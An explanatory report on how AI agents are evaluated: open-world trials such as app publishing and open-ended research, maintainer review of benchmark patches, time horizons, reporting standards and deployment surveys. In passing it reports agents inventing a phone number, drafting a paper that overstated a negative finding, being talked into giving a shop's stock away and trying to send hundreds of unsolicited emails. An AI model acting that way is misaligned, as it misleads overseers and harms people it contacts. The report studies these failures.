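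They argue that benchmarks overstate ability because every benchmark task needs a precise definition and an automatic check, and developers can train a model on any task with those properties. Some software for running benchmarks, such as Harbor, is also used to train models, so a model may have practised on very similar tasks even if the test itself stayed secret. Real jobs also include vague requests and surprises that fixed tasks leave out.

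Benchmarks can understate ability as well. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. It may also fail because its budget is too small. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run. Spending that much on each of hundreds of benchmark tasks would be too expensive.

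The second argument concerns what an agent can do at its best, with money and help, which is the right thing to measure for early warning of a new ability. The refund firm needs to know how the agent will usually perform, and an average over many requests is better evidence of that. Open-world trials are still useful to the firm because they reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to put in a test. For example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. After early losses, a later version reported a profit every week, yet journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. A refund test in which every simulated customer is honest would not reveal this kind of failure.

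### Publishing an app

The researchers started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app to test the non-programming work of publishing one, including security certificates, a public privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff.

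The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had its own Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They did this because they feared that it might otherwise not ask for help it was entitled to.

In 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. Its other serious mistake was inventing a phone number. The app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

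The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without any instruction, it found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A benchmark that stopped measuring at submission would have missed nearly all of the cost. A refund agent that waits for a courier to confirm a return could run up costs in the same way.

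The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer could use a similar agent to submit thousands of apps. One success justifies such a warning because it proves that an agent can succeed, but we can't infer much from it about how often the agent would. Statistically, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the trial did not test whether the agent could respond to them.

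### Answering an open research question

A later CRUX study gave agents a task that, unlike publishing an app, had no clear finish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Agents can't look up the findings because they are unpublished, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

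One paper, Personas, examined whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other, TabPFN, called for a detector that warns when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for renting processors.

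| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, although nine of 11 colleagues had predicted before the trial that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original authors.

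The transcripts show where the work went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They rejected promising ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data.
- When a reviewer criticised the design of a study, they added caveats instead of redesigning it.
- They didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent had ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
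- They managed their resources badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their money for model calls unspent.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject them without review.

The AI reviewers that criticised the agents' drafts raised many of the same objections as the experts, and they never recommended acceptance. Because both papers were bad, these rejections don't show whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper. The refund firm faces the same problem with any automatic checker, and should test it on good cases as well as bad ones.

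A single scaffold might have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Most of the failures recurred, although this agent found a real dataset to work with. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent to claim that no detector could exist. The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Their steps to limit their own bias included surveying colleagues for predictions and releasing both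 reviews. They also released the detailed transcripts for Personas, but withheld those for TabPFN because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public.

The poor quality of the two papers is well established, but it is much less certain that the finding applies more widely, because it covers only two questions and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited. Handling refunds takes far less originality than research, but a refund agent also has to notice when an approach isn't working and remember a rule from the start of a long conversation.

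### Patches that pass tests but fail review

Another way to compare a benchmark with real work is to keep its tasks but have the results graded by the people who would judge such work in practice. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks, and said whether they would accept each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

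Maintainers can disagree about good work too. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had really accepted, without saying which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that as the standard for human work:

adjusted rate = share of the agent's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted thus has an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's style. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

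The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. With it included, the average gap could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 29 points, which is still large. METR also found signs that the gap was growing over time, but these nearly disappeared when it counted only the best model at each date.

The comparison puts agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of acceptable work, and suspects that better prompts would fix many of the problems. The comparison also favours agents in one way, since the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply tests with a patch. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap doesn't describe current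 agents. The method will stay useful for longer, particularly the inclusion of human patches. Without them, METR would have reported a 35-point gap and blamed the agents for disagreements that also affect human programmers.

### When the tasks get too long to measure

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. This is a more intuitive measure of ability than a benchmark percentage, but it depends on having enough long tasks.

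By early 2026 METR was running short of long tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly everything in the test set. The set had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would take instead of timing one. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. In a note that month, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

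METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its next update, in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on programming. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

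This matches the CRUX study, where agents did the engineering but failed at choosing what to do. Both results rest on experts' opinions, but they suggest that a model's high score on automatically checkable tasks is a poor guide to how well it handles work that can't be checked that way. The refund firm, for example, can check whether the agent paid the right sum, but often can't check whether it was right to make an exception for a loyal customer.

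### How much a few trials can prove

Open-world trials don't allow most of the statistical analysis that benchmarks do. Two failures in two attempts, as with the two rejected papers, are compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. The transcripts make the CRUX result more convincing than that figure suggests, because the same mistakes recurred in every run, including two pilots and the repeat with another model. But this evidence depends on how the researchers read the transcripts, and they disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just stuck to their first conclusion.

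The trials also take a lot of work. The app experiment needed eight hours of preparation and two rehearsals before the real attempt. In the research study, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing transcripts, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Runs are also hard to repeat, because websites change and later agents may read about earlier attempts online. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* advises against using such trials to rank agents, both for these reasons and because chance differences between runs may be larger than the differences between models.

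Human help makes success harder to define. In the research study, the team fixed a bug, gave both agents an extra day and told them to rewrite their papers more clearly. These steps were reasonable for finding out what agents can do at their best, but the papers still failed. If the papers had succeeded, readers could have argued about how much credit the agents deserved. The CRUX team therefore recommends deciding beforehand what help is allowed and recording any help given.

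It also recommends saying exactly what a trial is meant to show. Carlini's compiler and a web browser that AI agents built at the company Cursor both drew sharply divided reactions. Both projects were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but users who tried the software ran into basic faults. Supporters and critics were often judging different claims.

### A trial on live requests

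The refund firm can borrow from these methods and avoid their main weakness, small samples, because it receives plenty of short requests. For a few weeks, the agent could work on each new request at the same time as an employee, with its payment tool switched off. As in a shadow evaluation, neither would see the other's answer. An experienced colleague would then grade both answers without knowing which was the agent's, as METR's maintainers did. If that colleague also rejects 10% of the employees' decisions, the firm will know not to hold the agent to a standard that its own staff don't meet.

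This trial would include customers who ramble, lie or stop replying, as often as they really occur. It can't show how customers would react to the agent's own questions, because they would be talking to the employee. To learn that, the firm has to let the agent deal with some customers itself, at first with a low limit on each payment and an employee approving each one.

The earlier cost example suggests how long to continue. Five wrong refunds in every 1,000 requests would cost $1,000, as much as all the cautious agent's failures, so the firm might want a wrong-refund rate below 0.5%. If an agent makes no wrong refunds in n requests, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. It would therefore need about 600 requests without a wrong refund. If one occurs, it would need about 950 requests in total, with no further wrong refunds.

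Employee approval protects the firm during the trial but hides what the agent would have done alone. The firm should record the payment the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, and count a wrong proposal as a wrong refund. It should also have software monitor the agent as it works and halt it if something looks wrong, because reading the transcript the next morning is too late to stop actions such as sending emails. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment that gives agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

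## Reporting results and meeting published standards

The refund firm now has results from past requests and a plan for a trial on live ones. The manager who will decide whether the agent may pay customers took no part in the testing and will see only a report. The supplier may want to repeat the test, and another firm may want to compare its own results, but the manager mainly needs to know what the firm can do based on the score.

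### What a report should contain

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a minimum for any evaluation report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses that it applies to
- what the evaluator measured, and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the uncertainty and other limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest

A supplier that tests its own agent has a reason to prefer a high score, and so does a tester the supplier pays. The institute wants evaluators to disclose the relationship so that readers can decide whether they also need an independent test. It doesn't propose banning tests that have this conflict of interest.

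Describing the method takes more detail than most testers expect. If a language model graded the answers, the report should give the model's version, its prompt and how much people checked its grading. The report should also state when the tasks were written, because correct answers can change. The institute's example is the question of who is prime minister of Canada. In the refund test, a request from last spring may have a different correct answer if the firm has since shortened its return period, so the report should state which version of the policy the grader applied.

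The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 13 reporting items for benchmark builders. Under the checklist, builders should publish the tasks and the evaluation harness, keep some tasks private, and plan to update the set. They should state which ability the benchmark tests and whether it compares models or complete agents. They should describe known flaws, what they did about them, and how much the flaws change scores. They should also report statistical uncertainty and explain how to read the results.

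The checklist's last two items are scores for people and for trivial agents, which help readers interpret an agent's score. A score of 80% is less impressive if employees score 97% on the same requests and an agent that does nothing scores 20%. SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, MLE-bench and WebArena all published their tasks and code, but only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, and none gave a score for a trivial agent. Such a score would have immediately revealed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

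### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information accompanies published results. They combined existing databases into one public record of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. To decide what the record should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

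Most sources report a score as a model, a benchmark and a number, which can leave it unclear what the number refers to. Reuel and colleagues traced a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. They therefore file every score under five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. A supplier that quotes "85% on τ-bench" should likewise say whether it means the retail or the airline tasks, and whether the agent had to succeed once or several times in a row.

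For each score, the database then computes four signals, which Reuel and colleagues based on questions that came up repeatedly in the interviews.

| Signal | Question | Main gap found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could somebody else run the test again? | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | Does the documentation explain the benchmark? | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the fields filled in |
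| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Only one party reported 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark |
| Comparability | Do different reports agree, and do their set-ups match? | Scores differ by over 5% in 94 of the 181 groups with results from several organisations |

For ordinary benchmarks, the reproducibility signal requires a result to report only the temperature and the limit on output length. For agents, it also requires the evaluation harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. No agent result in the database included the plan or the run limits. The standard is still low because it doesn't cover hardware, so a result could meet it and still be impossible to repeat.

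Developers documented their tests less fully than outside evaluators did. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which the database had results from both, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Agent benchmarks had the largest share of results that only the developer had reported, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

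These figures describe what a reader can find in one place, which may be less than developers have written down. The 10.7% for completeness is three fields out of 28. The database had matching documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had none, even if its paper answers many of the questions. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting and expect that any platform using the same sources would show them. The practical effect on buyers is similar whether a detail was never written down or appears only in a paper, because few buyers will search dozens of papers for a missing time limit.

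The comparability result needs more caution because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and takes no account of chance. If two testers each gave the same agent a different set of 50 tasks, and its true success rate was 80%, their scores would differ by more than five points about half the time. A difference above the threshold is therefore a reason to examine the two set-ups, but it does not show that either tester made a mistake. Of all the pairs that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold.

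Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks. They want to show readers what is missing without adding another form, because earlier forms took a lot of work and few developers filled them in. An incomplete card is still useful, but the only consequence for a developer that leaves every field empty is that readers notice.

### The official documents and their legal force

Several public bodies have published guidance on evaluation, most of it in 2026. Almost all of it is voluntary, and much is still in draft.

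| Document | Status | Subject | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026; voluntary | Automated benchmark tests | Yes |
| Guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Published July 2026; voluntary | Automated tests of language models | Not formally, though much of it applies |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft, July 2026; voluntary | Documentation of datasets and models | No |
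| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026; voluntary | How to design an assessment for one's own needs | Yes |
| NIST's AITE programme | Launched July 2026; voluntary | Blind tests that NIST runs | Not in its first phase |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety and security chapter, Appendix 3 | In force; companies choose whether to sign | Evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models | Only through duties on the model's developer |

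NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing to an official standard for agent benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes it as preliminary best practice for testing language models and agent systems. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The centre that wrote the draft has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its role as helping industry to develop voluntary standards, with no power to impose them.

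The network's guide leaves agents out because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated machines that agents work on. For agents, the network refers readers to the NIST draft, an unfinished government document, and to three pieces of research that nobody is required to follow: an example protocol from METR, the Princeton study of agent reliability, and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

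NIST has also begun work on formal standards. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents a draft that NIST plans to pass to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. The draft contains templates for describing datasets and models, but it excludes complete AI systems, such as a model together with its scaffold and tools, because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature. Even a perfect model document would therefore leave out much of what the refund firm needs to know about its agent.

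The draft also clarifies that "shall" in a voluntary standard marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform. The word creates no legal duty for anyone who makes no such claim, but a buyer can create one by requiring conformity in the contract.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Each assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. For the refund firm, one event could be the test on past requests and another the trial on live ones. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

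NIST runs the tests itself in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data they have never seen. Researchers can contribute datasets and receive results for leading models in return. The programme starts with models that interpret images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST plans to add other types of AI system later. NIST states that a published result is not a government endorsement.

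Of these documents, only the EU Code is directly connected to binding law. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models, and signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. As the network notes in its guide, Appendix 3 requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity when its result is sound under the conditions of the test, without faults such as a broken grader. Duties under the Code fall on the company that developed the model, not on a shop that uses the model to pay refunds.

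### Which document asks for what

The next table compares the three documents that give evaluators specific instructions. The NIST column relies on Princeton University researchers' comment on the draft, which goes through its practices in order.

| Step | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network's guide | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define it first | Define it first and include it in the report | Report it, with the uses it covers |
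| System description | Document the settings | Record the model version, host, code version and settings | Report the version, settings and prompts |
| Validity checks | Choose benchmarks that fit the purpose, and look for bugs | The same, and compare automated grading with people's | Explain why the measure suits the purpose |
| Repeated runs | Optional, depending on cost and uncertainty | Several per task, as the budget allows | No specific request |
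| Changed conditions | Discusses tests of sensitivity to prompts | No specific request | No specific request |
| Transcript review | Lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice | Read them, especially failed or odd runs | Report how far people checked automated scores |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes, in almost every evaluation |
| Disclosure | Share details and data, and qualify the claims | Keep full logs, including the grader's | As much as is safe, including conflicts of interest |

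Each requirement in Appendix 3 of the EU Code involves several steps, so the appendix doesn't fit neatly into these rows. An evaluator can't show that a result is reproducible without describing the system, or show external validity without comparing the test conditions with real ones. NIST AI 200-2 lets the organisation choose the measurements, while in AITE, NIST chooses them.

The three documents agree on purpose, system description and uncertainty. For uncertainty, evaluators can also use the statistical models in NIST's companion report, AI 800-3. The documents agree least on repeated runs and changed conditions, which matter most for an agent that works alone. None of them requires evidence that an agent gives the same result twice, can handle a payment service failure, or asks for help when it should. A supplier could follow all three and still report only the average result from one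 run per task under ideal conditions, as long as it described the test accurately.

### Reliability as an objective

The researchers from Princeton University want NIST to close this gap. They start from NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation for every other quality of a trustworthy system. The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Yet the AI 800-2 draft concentrates on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to qualities such as robustness.

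They ask NIST to name reliability as a separate objective and to change the later practices to match. Evaluators would run each task several times, vary the wording and the environment, and ask the agent how confident it is, a step the draft omits. Reports would describe the worst failures as well as the average result. NIST would also warn evaluators not to treat a single run as evidence of reliable performance, or a rise in accuracy as a rise in reliability.

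The comment gives another reason to report known faults in a benchmark. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task looks overconfident as well as incorrect. When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. The researchers conclude that grading errors distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

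Their case is strong for an agent that works without supervision, because a single score can't show whether its failures are predictable. But the comment goes further and calls repeated runs a "fundamental protocol requirement" for evaluations, which seems too broad. An evaluator who only wants an average success rate usually does better to spend the money on new tasks. The network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with little money should prioritise.

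Listing reliability as an objective would handle this better than a universal rule. An evaluator who claims an agent can work alone would have to repeat runs and vary the conditions, while one who ranks models for a shortlist would not. The Princeton researchers recommend a similar principle from aviation, where the reliability target an aircraft system must meet depends on how serious its failure would be.

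### Common tests and tailored tests

The official projects take two different approaches. In AITE, every model faces the same data, metrics and scoring, so that developers can compare their results. With AI 200-2, organisations build their own assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.)

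The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* supports tailoring. It reports that members of the international network discussed the question in December 2025 and stressed that a test must fit the setting where people will use the system and reflect how they really interact with it. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the steps that the Singapore institute covers include building a realistic test environment, collecting representative data, and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. This approach suits the refund firm because no public benchmark reproduces its customers and policy. NIST likewise warns that AITE's first tests are too few to predict performance in every real use.

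Tailored tests also have drawbacks. If forty shops each design a refund test, no shop can use another's result, and the supplier must take part in forty trials. Small shops may not be able to afford a test at all. A firm that wants to approve an agent could also follow every stage of a careful method but choose tasks that the agent is sure to pass.

A sensible compromise is to standardise the method and the report but let users choose the tasks. NIST plans roughly this for its standard on testing and evaluation, which is still an outline. The standard will provide a general framework in which organisations set their own requirements, and will not focus on specific methods. This keeps it useful for many kinds of AI, but two firms could conform to it and still produce scores that nobody can compare. Shops could reduce that problem by using a small shared set of refund tasks to compare agents,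 alongside their own tasks to check whether an agent suits their business.

### When the standard becomes the target

Rigid standards carry a risk similar to contamination. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that they could encourage gaming and hold back better methods. It also recommends withholding a large part of each benchmark's test data. Publishing even half can do harm, because developers can use those tasks to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Evaluators have not agreed on how much to withhold.

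Secrecy makes faults harder to find, so the institute proposes giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get a description of the data and how the evaluator checked it. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls, and developers would receive the findings they need to repair their systems. This would also keep instructions for cyberattacks or weapons out of public reports.

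The refund firm can do this on a small scale by describing each failure in enough detail for the supplier to fix it, while keeping the original requests for a second test.

People can game a reporting form by choosing what to report. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every request and its supplier runs it ten times on the same 50 requests, the best of the ten scores will average about 88%. The supplier could report only that run, with the correct settings, a complete transcript and a confidence interval, and every entry on the form would be true.

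Two entries make this kind of selection harder. The first is the number of runs and settings the tester tried, which the network asks evaluators to record along with the reasons for rejecting any of them. The second is a preregistration, a plan the tester wrote before collecting results. The network calls preregistration best practice, but the database that Reuel and colleagues built contained no link to a preregistered plan for any benchmark.

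### A report form for the refund agent

The form below collects these requirements on one page. Its entries continue the invented example and cover only the 200 ordinary returns, because the firm is leaving the other kinds of request to its staff for now.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision to make | May the agent refund ordinary returns within the time limit without an employee's approval? |
| Limits set before testing | At least 80% of requests completed, and fewer than 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 |
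| System | Supplier's agent, version 3.2; model version of 14 October 2026; supplier's own scaffold and prompts (copy attached); medium reasoning effort; at most five minutes and $0.50 per request |
| Tasks | 200 requests drawn at random from 600 past returns, with the employees' decisions removed; current refund policy |
| Grader | Compares the final order records and checks for an identity check before payment. A correct script scored 100%. A script that paid the wrong account scored 0%, and so did an agent that did nothing |
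| Main result | 180 of 200 completed (90%; 95% interval 85% to 93%). Employees completed 97 of 100 |
| Failures | 14 requests passed to staff without need and 6 valid refunds refused. No wrong refunds, so the true rate is probably below 1.5% |
| Repeated runs | 50 requests, five runs each: 43 always passed, 3 always failed, 4 gave mixed results |
| Changed conditions | Reworded requests: 174 of 200 completed, against 180 and 177 in two unchanged runs. Payment service timed out after paying: the agent paid twice in 2 of 20 cases |
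| Transcript review | Employees read all 20 failures and 40 random passes and found no grading errors. Up to about 7% of passes could still be wrong |
| Cost | $0.21 per request on average, including failures |
| Settings tried | One, as supplied |
| Not tested | Other kinds of refund, dishonest customers, the holiday season |
| Tester and interests | The firm's own staff. The supplier provided the trial free of charge |
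| Withheld | The supplier received a description of each failure but none of the requests |
| Decision | Not yet. The 200 requests are too few to show that wrong refunds stay below the limit, and the supplier must first prevent double payments. Then a trial on 600 live requests, with an employee approving each payment |
| Test again when | The model, scaffold, tools or refund policy changes |

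## Whether missing standards hold back trustworthy deployment

The refund firm's report ends with "not yet" because the firm has tested too few requests and the agent sometimes pays twice. Would the answer have been different if the industry had agreed on how to test agents? People may blame missing standards for slowing deployment, for letting companies deploy agents without good evidence, or for stopping buyers and regulators from comparing products. These claims need separate evidence, because a fact that supports one can count against another. For example, if agents spread quickly without agreed tests, missing standards can't be slowing deployment much, but companies may be deploying more agents without good evidence.

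### Do missing standards slow deployment?

The US government acts on the assumption that standards speed up adoption. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to see agents "widely adopted with confidence". It supports voluntary industry standards, shared protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. Its early requests for public comment were about security, identity and authorisation, which have more to do with what an agent may access than with how well it works. A NIST presentation, *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, also describes measurement and standards as a way to strengthen trust and speed up adoption. Both documents state aims, and neither offers evidence that firms are waiting for a standard.

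Tabassi and colleagues summarised the views of experts who met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, in October 2025. According to the summary, published in April 2026, agents are at a "Wright Brothers" stage, able to give impressive demonstrations but not reliable enough for sustained use. The summary calls for field tests, such as controlled pilots, and for monitoring after deployment. It also warns that certification will lack a firm basis as long as benchmark results don't reliably predict how agents behave in use.

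The workshop summary lists other obstacles, including unclear liability, the cost of evaluation, and companies whose workflows were designed only for people. All of this is informed opinion, and the summary doesn't report how many participants held each view. Because the meeting was about measurement, it is also poor evidence of how measurement ranks against other problems.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 practitioners whose agents were in pilot or production use. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and scalability, was the top challenge for 38% of respondents. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

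Those answers suggest that missing standards are not the main obstacle, but the categories overlap. A team that can't tell whether its agent is reliable might well choose technical performance as its answer. In the interviews, seven of the 20 teams had to rely on expert review while they built their own test sets, because their tests had gaps. Five had trouble connecting agents to older systems with existing security and compliance rules.

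A general standard would not have filled most of those gaps, because the teams lacked tests for their own work and would still have had to do most of the work of building them. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data because their fields had no public test data. A third said that a standard benchmark was not feasible because every client had its own tools and local ways of speaking.

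The sample of 86 deployed systems also leaves out firms that rejected agents because they couldn't judge them, and those firms could best answer the question. Similarly, the interviewed teams called running costs negligible compared with experts' pay, but a firm that found agents too expensive would probably not have deployed one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey probably favoured their own professional networks.

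Agents have spread without an agreed method of testing them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That could mean one small trial, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. But 26% of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey served between tens of thousands and over a million users a day.

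This rules out the strong claim that firms won't deploy agents without standards. Adoption might still have been faster with standards, but testing that would require comparing similar industries with and without them. Even good test results may not be enough for adoption. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users.

The case that weak evidence delays autonomy is stronger. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting them plan freely. Similarly, the refund firm could use its agent to prepare refunds for an employee to approve once the double payments are fixed, but it can't yet justify removing the employee.

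### Are agents in use without good evidence?

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for their agent. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work.

Only 31 people answered the study's question about evaluation methods, and 23 of them said they used human checks. They could choose several methods, so some may have used others too. The study's best-known claim, that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", is therefore too strongly worded. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 74% figure would run from 57% to 86%.

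Teams without a benchmark can still have evidence of how well an agent works. If an agent suggests repairs and an engineer approves each one, the engineer evaluates the agent every day. The lack of a formal test matters more when nobody checks the agent before it acts.

There is little public evidence about such agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, looking for public information in 45 categories, eight of them about safety and evaluation. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight categories.

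| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

Browser and business agents can also be the most autonomous once running, so disclosure tends to be poorest where people intervene least. This pattern is rough because the sample includes only five browser agents. One of them, Perplexity's Comet, proceeds without asking for approval once a user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no outside testing and no benchmark results.

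Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document for the agent itself. For the rest, a buyer could at best read safety documents for the underlying model, which don't cover the scaffold and tools that turn a model's mistake into an action.

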